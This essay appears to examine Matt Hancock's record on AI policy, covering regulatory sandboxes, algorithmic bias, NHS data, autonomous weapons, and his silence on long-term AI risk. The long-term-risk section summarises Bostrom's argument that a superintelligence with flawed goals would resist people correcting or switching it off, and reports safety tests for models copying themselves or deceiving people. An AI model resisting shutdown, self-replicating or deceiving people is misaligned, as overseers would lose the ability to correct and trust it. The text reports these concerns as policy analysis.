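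Hancock also wanted regulators to change their attitude, following the model of the Financial Conduct Authority's regulatory sandbox, in which firms test products on real customers without meeting all the usual requirements. He told the Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence that a traditional regulator says "Not unless you can prove that it works". This can be impossible for a new product, because the firm needs customers to gather the evidence. In a sandbox, the regulator allows the trial, monitors the results and writes formal rules later if they are needed. At Davos in January 2018, Hancock said that the ICO was adopting the approach for big data and the Civil Aviation Authority for drones. A £10 million Regulators' Pioneer Fund would encourage others to follow.

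A sandbox works best when harm is common and shows up quickly. Suppose a lender tests an AI system on 1,000 customers, and the system makes a disastrous mistake with one customer in 10,000. The trial has only about a 10 per cent chance of revealing even one such mistake. If a million people then use the system, about 100 will suffer. The regulator therefore has to keep monitoring the system after the trial, which takes skilled people.

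Lord Puttnam, who had tabled an amendment to remove the cap on salaries at the ICO, said he could not see how the office would otherwise attract the lawyers it needed. Hancock replied that the Commissioner must have all the support she needed and that Puttnam had made "a very good point", but he did not say he would accept the amendment.

### From libertarian to liberal values

Hancock was more willing to discuss new laws for the internet. At the Margaret Thatcher Conference on Security in June 2017, he said that the internet had begun with "a libertarian dream" that people would behave well without rules, but that the dream had failed because some people behave badly online, as they do offline. He argued that the limits Britain had developed over generations, such as the law against inciting violence, should therefore apply to social media posts as they do to leaflets.

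This was the thinking behind the Digital Charter, a programme of work on rules for the online world that included data ethics and the CDEI. At Davos, Hancock said the Charter would move the philosophy of the internet "from libertarian to liberal values", which meant cherishing freedom "but not the freedom to harm others". This would come partly from changing what people expected of one another, and might also need legislation.

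The principle is close to John Stuart Mill's. It suits threats and incitement well because the victim can usually see what has happened, but it is harder to apply to automated decisions. Someone refused a loan by a computer often cannot find out whether the decision was unfair or they are simply a bad risk.

### Biased and opaque algorithms

In his question to the Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, Lord Hollick mentioned explainability, meaning whether anyone can say why a system reached its decision. Hancock did not address it in his reply. He rarely mentions explainability or bias in his speeches on AI. The clearest exception is *Matt Hancock speaking at VivaTech in Paris*, from May 2018, in which he said that algorithms were becoming "increasingly complex, and at times opaque", yet people were trusting them with more and more decisions. He then asked what should happen if the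 algorithms began to show "subconscious biases around gender and race".

Hancock said that AI now needed laws and norms of its own, as the printing press and the motor car once did. He did not suggest a law, but pointed to the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), which would work with companies such as Microsoft, DeepMind and IBM.

That same month, a House of Commons committee explained the problem more fully in *Algorithms in decision-making*. It said that a system that learns from examples can pick up discrimination from them, because the examples may be incomplete or unrepresentative of the people the system is later used to judge. The committee gave recruitment as a case where this could lead to race or gender discrimination, which it considered as unacceptable as discrimination by humans.

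Hancock's department, DCMS, was also more specific than he was. In the June consultation, it warned that employers might reject job applications "without clear explanation" and that automated tools might reproduce inequities in criminal justice. It noted that the new Data Protection Act would require organisations to tell people when they had made an automated decision about them. This makes automated decisions less opaque, but the duty covers only decisions a computer makes alone, so if a manager reviews the software's ranking and makes the final choice, the applicant may never learn that software was involved.

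In the autumn of 2018, after Hancock had moved to Health, the government asked the CDEI to study bias. At Health, too, the plainest commitment came from officials. When the NHS planned an AI laboratory in 2019, his department said the lab would inspect algorithms already in use to make systems "fairer, more robust", according to Health Estate Journal's *National AI lab to address some of the biggest challenges in healthcare*. Hancock deserves credit for raising the issue of bias in Paris, but he only posed it as a question.

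### AI and patient data in the NHS

At NHS Expo in September 2018, Hancock, by then Health Secretary, made an argument much like his 2016 one about data, saying that the biggest risk was "not doing digital transformation". This time he had a better example. His sister had nearly died of a head injury the year before, and six months later her GP knew nothing about the accident or her treatment. Patients are put in danger when hospitals and surgeries cannot exchange records, so doing nothing also harms people.

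Hancock also addressed care.data, a scheme to pool patients' GP records that the NHS abandoned in 2016 after public objections. He said the lesson was to be "up front with patients about what we are doing and why" rather than to leave patient data alone, since patients would consent if people they trusted explained the benefits. His department had just published a draft code of conduct for AI and other data-driven technology in health.

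This is Hancock's strongest argument about trust, but it leaves out money. At the Lords hearing, Viscount Ridley and Lord Hollick had asked how the NHS would get proper value for its data, and Hancock had talked about privacy and regulation without answering. Martin Severs of NHS Digital had suggested to the same Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence that companies might sell the NHS a product more cheaply if they had built it with patients' data. He thought most people would find that fair. Patients may well care as much about whether the NHS gets a fair deal as about confidentiality.

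At the Onward launch in July 2019, Hancock said the NHS should test digital technology differently from drugs. A drug takes ten years to create and test, he said, and this "rightly adheres to the precautionary principle", the rule that a new thing should be shown to be safe before it is widely used. He said digital technology called for "trying things out, learning as we go along". A week later, in *Keeping Britain at the forefront of healthtech*, he added that once NHSX had set its national standards it would "take a step back and let the innovators innovate".

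The distinction works well for an app that books appointments, whose mistakes are minor and quick to fix, but badly for AI that makes diagnoses, which is digital yet can injure a patient as a drug can. Hancock had told NHS Expo that the system at Moorfields Eye Hospital identified eye diseases with 94 per cent accuracy. Whether six wrong answers in every hundred is a good result depends on how often eye specialists are wrong and which patients the system misdiagnoses. Finding out requires a careful comparison before wide use, much as for a drug. Severs had told the Lords that such systems should be registered with the medical devices regulator and monitored after they went on sale, and that the NHS did not yet have a robust way of checking them.

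Hancock still wanted some rules. In a video quoted in Digital Health's *AI Lab will ‘train’ algorithms and develop frameworks, Hancock says* (2019), he said the AI laboratory would be a "controlled environment" for training and testing algorithms, and that it was ultimately about getting "the right laws and ethical frameworks in place". But he did not say which digital tools needed the stricter kind of test, which matters more for patients than whether a tool is digital.

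### Can advice earn trust?

Critics, including medConfidential, which campaigns for the privacy of medical records, doubted that a body with no powers could make AI trustworthy. Soon after the Lords hearing, *Ethics (and the lack thereof) and Data Processing by Government*, by medConfidential, argued that the government was putting AI ethics under political control. It quoted Hancock as saying that the new body "is not independent". The transcript shows that he said this about the Office for AI, a team of civil servants. medConfidential had combined that answer with a later one about the CDEI.

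medConfidential was nonetheless partly right about the CDEI. Its chair answered to the Digital Secretary and had to agree each year's work with that minister, according to DCMS's *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation* (2018), the government's response to the consultation. A minister could therefore keep an awkward subject off the list. Some of the charities and academics who responded had a different worry, that the CDEI could not challenge unethical practice while staying close to industry. Some businesses complained that it would pay too much attention to ethics.

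The best defence of the CDEI is that it did not need powers if it could persuade bodies that had them. There is some evidence that it did. *Appendix A update on algorithmic bias* reports that by 2021 the Equality and Human Rights Commission was consulting the CDEI on guidance about AI and the public sector equality duty. That duty is law, so the CDEI's advice could affect what public bodies had to do. But this works only where a law already exists and a regulator is willing to enforce it. Otherwise, an adviser can only point out the gap and hope that ministers act.

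The CDEI's start resembled that of the fertility regulator, a comparison Hancock could also have made. Mary Warnock's committee of inquiry reported in 1984, and Parliament passed the law that created the regulator in 1990. In 2018, DCMS promised to put the CDEI on a statutory footing "as soon as possible", and called this critical to its independence and authority.

The law was never passed. The CDEI took a tougher line than Hancock, writing in *Creating an environment for ethical innovation to thrive* (2020) that innovation should be "ethical innovation, or none at all" and so accepting that ethics must sometimes take priority. But the government disbanded the CDEI's board of outside experts in 2023, and in February 2024 renamed the CDEI the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The guidance for civil servants has lasted longer,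 and officials reissued it in December 2025 as the Data and AI Ethics Framework, with a new self-assessment tool, according to Data in Government's *Building trust in data and AI* (2025).

Hancock's view of regulation lasted too. In a white paper of March 2023, the government again left AI to existing regulators, and at the end of 2025 Britain still had no general AI law or single AI regulator. In 2023 and again in 2025, Lord Holmes of Richmond, one of the peers who had questioned Hancock in 2017, introduced a bill to create an AI authority, both times without government support.

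## Advanced AI and long-term risk

Hancock's approach to regulation assumed that people could test AI systems and correct them when they went wrong. Some researchers doubted that this would be true of advanced AI, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. They feared that people might lose control of such a system and that, at worst, it might cause human extinction. Hancock spoke publicly about closely related subjects several times but never raised this one in his main speeches on technology.

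### "Dark new threats"

At the Margaret Thatcher Conference on Security in June 2017, after mentioning AI and the automation of work done "increasingly by brain", Hancock said that technological change offered great promise for humanity but could also "bring dark new threats". He went on to describe lost jobs and harm online, such as danger to children, misuse of customers' data and terrorists planning attacks. He gave these as examples, saying "let's just take two areas".

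A year later, at the Future of Work Summit, he said that AI might have more impact than almost any earlier technology because "it learns for itself". He was talking about the economy, but researchers who worried about advanced AI started from much the same idea. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom set out their argument in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. AI research is intellectual work, so a system good enough at it can help design a better system, which can help design a better one still. This might end in a superintelligence, a machine far more capable than any person. Its designers would have to give it goals, and they might get them slightly wrong. The machine would then have a reason to stop people from correcting it, because it could not achieve its current goals if people changed them or switched it off.

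People can dispute each step. A system may learn a great deal without becoming good at AI research, and engineers may find reliable ways to set its goals. But anyone who thinks AI is powerful because it learns for itself has reason to ask how far that learning could go.

Hancock came closest to an answer in October 2017, when he said he was "profoundly confident" that people could make technology work for humanity, because it "is made by man, so it can be hewn to build a better future". This reasoning is more convincing for a bridge, whose engineers know what each part does, than for machine learning, where programmers do not write the rules that the system ends up following. Michael Wooldridge, the head of computer science at Oxford, had told the Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence six days earlier that AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, was world-class but that nobody could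 extract its strategy.

Hancock also told the Future of Work Summit that businesses would adopt new technologies whether or not the country chose to. If that is right, governments can shape how people use a technology but not whether it arrives. That still leaves plenty to decide about most technologies, but the most important decisions about advanced AI may be whether to build it and how fast.

Hancock did not mention superintelligence, loss of control or extinction in any of these three speeches, or in the Keith Joseph lecture, his evidence to the Lords or his speech at the Onward launch. In the lecture he dismissed "techno-pessimists" who forecast that the average human would become obsolete, but he meant obsolete as a worker. None of this shows what he thought in private.

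### What only humans can do

Hancock was confident about people's future partly because he thought machines could not do some kinds of work. In the Keith Joseph lecture of June 2016, he listed jobs "that only we humans can" do, including making scientific breakthroughs, writing thrilling books, coming up with business ideas, and caring for, teaching and motivating one another. In June 2018 he said that machines "will never be able to" connect people or have "creative sparks". By July 2019 he was slightly more cautious, saying that the caring professions connect with people in a way that machines can't "and probably never will".

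He was wrong about scientific breakthroughs, at least in mathematics. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the American company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. He had found the proof with the company's AI, Claude (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, November 2026). It was written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026). Alpöge guided the work, so it could still be called a human breakthrough made with a very good tool, but he also said that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line" (Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026). A month earlier, OpenAI had published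 an unreleased model's work on hundreds of other problems, mostly produced from a single prompt per problem (Zvi Mowshowitz, *New Math from OpenAI*, October 2026).

Original research is the most important item on the list for long-term risk, because if machines can do it, they can probably do some of the research that improves machines.

A proof is just as useful whoever finds it, but whether it matters who wrote a book depends on what the reader wants from it. Someone who buys a thriller for a train journey may not mind who wrote it if the plot is good, so a thriller written by AI keeps its value. A war memoir written by AI does not, because its readers want to know that the author was there.

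Teaching was already a doubtful example when Hancock spoke. The House of Lords committee noted in April 2018 that schools and families were increasingly using software that tracked a pupil's progress and chose lessons accordingly. It is harder for software to replace a teacher whom a pupil does not want to disappoint.

Hancock had a stronger case on care work, which he said in 2016 "can't be done by machines". Much of it is physical. When the testing firm Artificial Analysis had language models control a simulated humanoid robot, the best of them succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts, according to *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026). That success rate is too low for lifting a frail person out of bed. Wendy Hall, who had co-written the government's AI review, made a similar point to the Lords in October 2017, but she was more careful and put a time limit on it, which Hancock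 had not. She did not expect robots to be able, within the next ten years, to look after someone like her mother, who had needed a lot of help at 96.

Many people now turn to machines for company. In a Gallup study of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, 33 per cent had used AI as a companion and 68 per cent had asked it for advice, as 404 Media reported in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (November 2026). Those who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness, but this does not show that the AI made them lonely, because lonely people may be more likely to seek its company. About 93 per cent had at least one strong friendship in person, which suggests that few had given up human friends for artificial ones.

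Machines can produce conversation that people find comforting, which Hancock did not expect, but they cannot supply another person. A patient may value a nurse's sympathy because the nurse sits down despite having other things to do, and better software would not change that. This is the best version of Hancock's claim, but it is about what people want. It protects fewer jobs than he hoped, because the patient often isn't the one paying, and a council short of money may buy the machine.

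In the Keith Joseph lecture, Hancock had made fun of experts who underestimated technology. He cited the Post Office engineer who saw no need for telephones because Britain had plenty of messenger boys, and quoted the computing pioneer John von Neumann as saying in 1949 that computers had reached their limits. A few minutes later, Hancock made his own predictions, listing what people would still do rather than machines.

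### Autonomous weapons

Hancock answered one question on autonomous weapons, at the Lords hearing in December 2017. Viscount Ridley asked whether the Ministry of Defence still defined them as weapons capable of understanding "higher-level intent and direction". Witnesses had told the committee that almost no weapon would meet this threshold in the foreseeable future.

Hancock replied that countries had not agreed on a definition. He said existing humanitarian law, which governs armed conflict, was sufficient to regulate any such weapons that might be developed. He added that the right place to discuss them was the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose expert group had made progress in Geneva the month before. He did not say whether the ministry still used its definition.

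This has some merit. The law already forbids deliberate attacks on civilians, whatever weapon an army uses, and an agreement is more useful if the main military powers help to write it. But Richard Moyes of Article 36, a group that campaigns on weapons, had explained the weakness of relying on existing law in evidence from May 2016, published in the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Robotics and artificial intelligence* (2016). A commander must judge whether each attack is proportionate, which is possible for a strike on a few vehicles parked together. If a weapon travels across several towns, hitting any vehicle that fits a description, the whole journey may count as one attack. The commander cannot then know who will be standing near each target, so nobody can make the judgement that the law still requires.

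The ministry's definition also excluded weapons that were nearly available. Wooldridge had asked the Lords to imagine a cheap drone, carrying an explosive, a camera and a small computer, that flies around London until it recognises a human being, then blows up. He said a smart master's student could build one. The drone would not count as autonomous under the definition because it does not understand anyone's intent.

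The Lords asked the government to align its definition with other countries' within eight months. The ministry had "no plans" to change it, according to the Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy's *Government response to House of Lords Artificial Intelligence Select Committee's Report* (2018).

### What researchers told Parliament

Moyes gave his evidence on 24 May 2016, two weeks before the Keith Joseph lecture, alongside Owen Cotton-Barratt of the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford research group that Bostrom ran. Nicola Blackwood, who chaired the committee, asked how close the world was to intelligent general-purpose machines.

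Cotton-Barratt said it was extremely hard to be confident about when AI would reach human level in almost all domains, but he cited surveys of people who worked on AI. The average expert gave this an even chance of happening by some date between 2040 and 2050, and about a 10 per cent chance of happening in the 2020s. He acknowledged that people who choose to work on AI may be optimistic about it. Nick Jennings, from the Royal Society's working group on machine learning, had told the same MPs that general AI was "an extremely long way away".

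Cotton-Barratt told the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee that legislators should not try to settle the long-term questions yet. But when they wrote rules for the systems of the next few years, they should ask whether those rules would still work for much more powerful ones, because early arrangements tend to last. He also wanted more research on how to understand what learning systems were doing and how to align them with human interests. He said it would be too early for such work on most technologies, but AI might transform society so completely that it was worth designing ahead. Reasonable people disagreed about whether alignment would be easy or hard, and he thought it unwise to assume it would be easy.

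Bostrom appeared at the first session of the Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, on 10 October 2017. Lord Clement-Jones asked about the coming decade, and Bostrom mostly kept to that period, mentioning self-driving cars, surveillance and autonomous weapons. He said that AI was good at recognising patterns but had little common sense or real understanding of language, and that nobody knew how much this would change in ten years.

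Lord Giddens could not see how machines would ever master meaning, because he thought they would have to live in the world and know human society to do so. Bostrom replied that older programs had used symbols that meant nothing to them, but newer ones learned what an apple was from many pictures, and a robot could learn from handling real apples. Giddens was therefore more doubtful about advanced AI than his later questions to Hancock about jobs might suggest.

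Bostrom said little about the longer term. He suggested that Britain start setting out a vision of AI for the common good, so that the arrival of machine intelligence would benefit "all of humanity" and not just one company or country. He added that this was not a matter for next year's laws. He did not mention extinction or loss of control, so his evidence was a very mild version of his views.

Wooldridge told the same session that general AI was "not in sight at the moment". But he described it as the dream of conscious machines, and a machine could be dangerous without being conscious, so his answer did not settle whether advanced AI was a risk.

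Hancock told the Lords two months later that he had followed their evidence sessions. None of the peers asked him about superintelligence, not even Viscount Ridley, who had debated with Bostrom in Mexico the year before.

In April 2018, the House of Lords committee reported that it had discussed superintelligent machines but thought AI's real risks and opportunities "far more mundane, yet still pressing". It also called for a global summit on rules for AI. The Entrepreneurs Network's *Artificial Intelligence* (2018), published the next day, criticised the Lords for passing over superintelligence.

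Hancock's department joined in the government's reply that June. Ministers agreed with the Lords that a general AI law would be inappropriate and promised a working group to "scan the horizon" for areas where regulation needed to adapt. The group could have considered advanced AI, but the government did not mention the subject in its answers on criminal misuse, weapons or regulation.

### Near-term problems or a gap in foresight?

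There is a good case for what Hancock did. AI systems in 2017 did narrow tasks, and leading computer scientists were telling Parliament that more general AI was far away. Biased software and lost jobs needed attention whatever happened later. A digital minister who talked about extinction might also have alarmed the public he was trying to reassure. Even the researchers most concerned about advanced AI were not asking him for a law.

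The measures they asked for were cheap, however. The government could have paid for more research on controlling AI, and checked new rules against the possibility of much stronger systems, without neglecting anything else. A 10 per cent chance of human-level AI by the end of the 2020s was enough to justify that, even if the surveys were only roughly right. Hancock also had less excuse than most for treating the possibility as remote, because he kept telling audiences that change would only get faster. In October 2017 he said that one of Parliament's roles was "to look to the horizon". He was also setting up an advisory body on data ethics, which could have considered the question.

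His silence is therefore better described as a gap in foresight than as a sensible choice of priorities, though most of the people whose job was to question him shared it.

### Ministers on superintelligence in 2025 and 2026

In December 2025 the British minister Baroness Lloyd of Effra said, in answer to a written question about superintelligent AI, that there was considerable uncertainty but that the possibility of such systems "must be taken seriously". The exchange appears in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

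The government also founded the AI Safety Institute, now called the AI Security Institute, in 2023 to study these risks. According to Westminster Brief's *AI Superintelligence*, a minister told the Lords that the Institute had run more than 30 tests in a couple of months. It was checking whether the most advanced models would cross "clear red lines", such as copying themselves without human help or deceiving people. This is close to the research that Cotton-Barratt wanted in 2016.

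In January 2026 a minister said the Institute's work would include "pathways towards any kind of superintelligence" (Hansard, *Superintelligent AI*, 2026). Existing regulators would still regulate AI, as Hancock had wanted, but the Institute's findings would now guide them. Lord Hunt of Kings Heath replied by quoting the Institute's warning that the worst case was a "catastrophic, irreversible loss of control".

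Some politicians want the government to go further. A former Defence Secretary, writing for the defence think tank RUSI, compared the threat from superintelligence to nuclear war and called for a ban on developing it. In the Lords, a peer pressed ministers on their promise to consult and legislate on the subject, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*. Others see less urgency. One peer who favoured light regulation told the House that most experts expected artificial general intelligence between 2040 and 2045, "if at all". Cotton-Barratt gave MPs much the same dates in 2016, when AI could not yet hold a conversation or help to prove the Riemann hypothesis.
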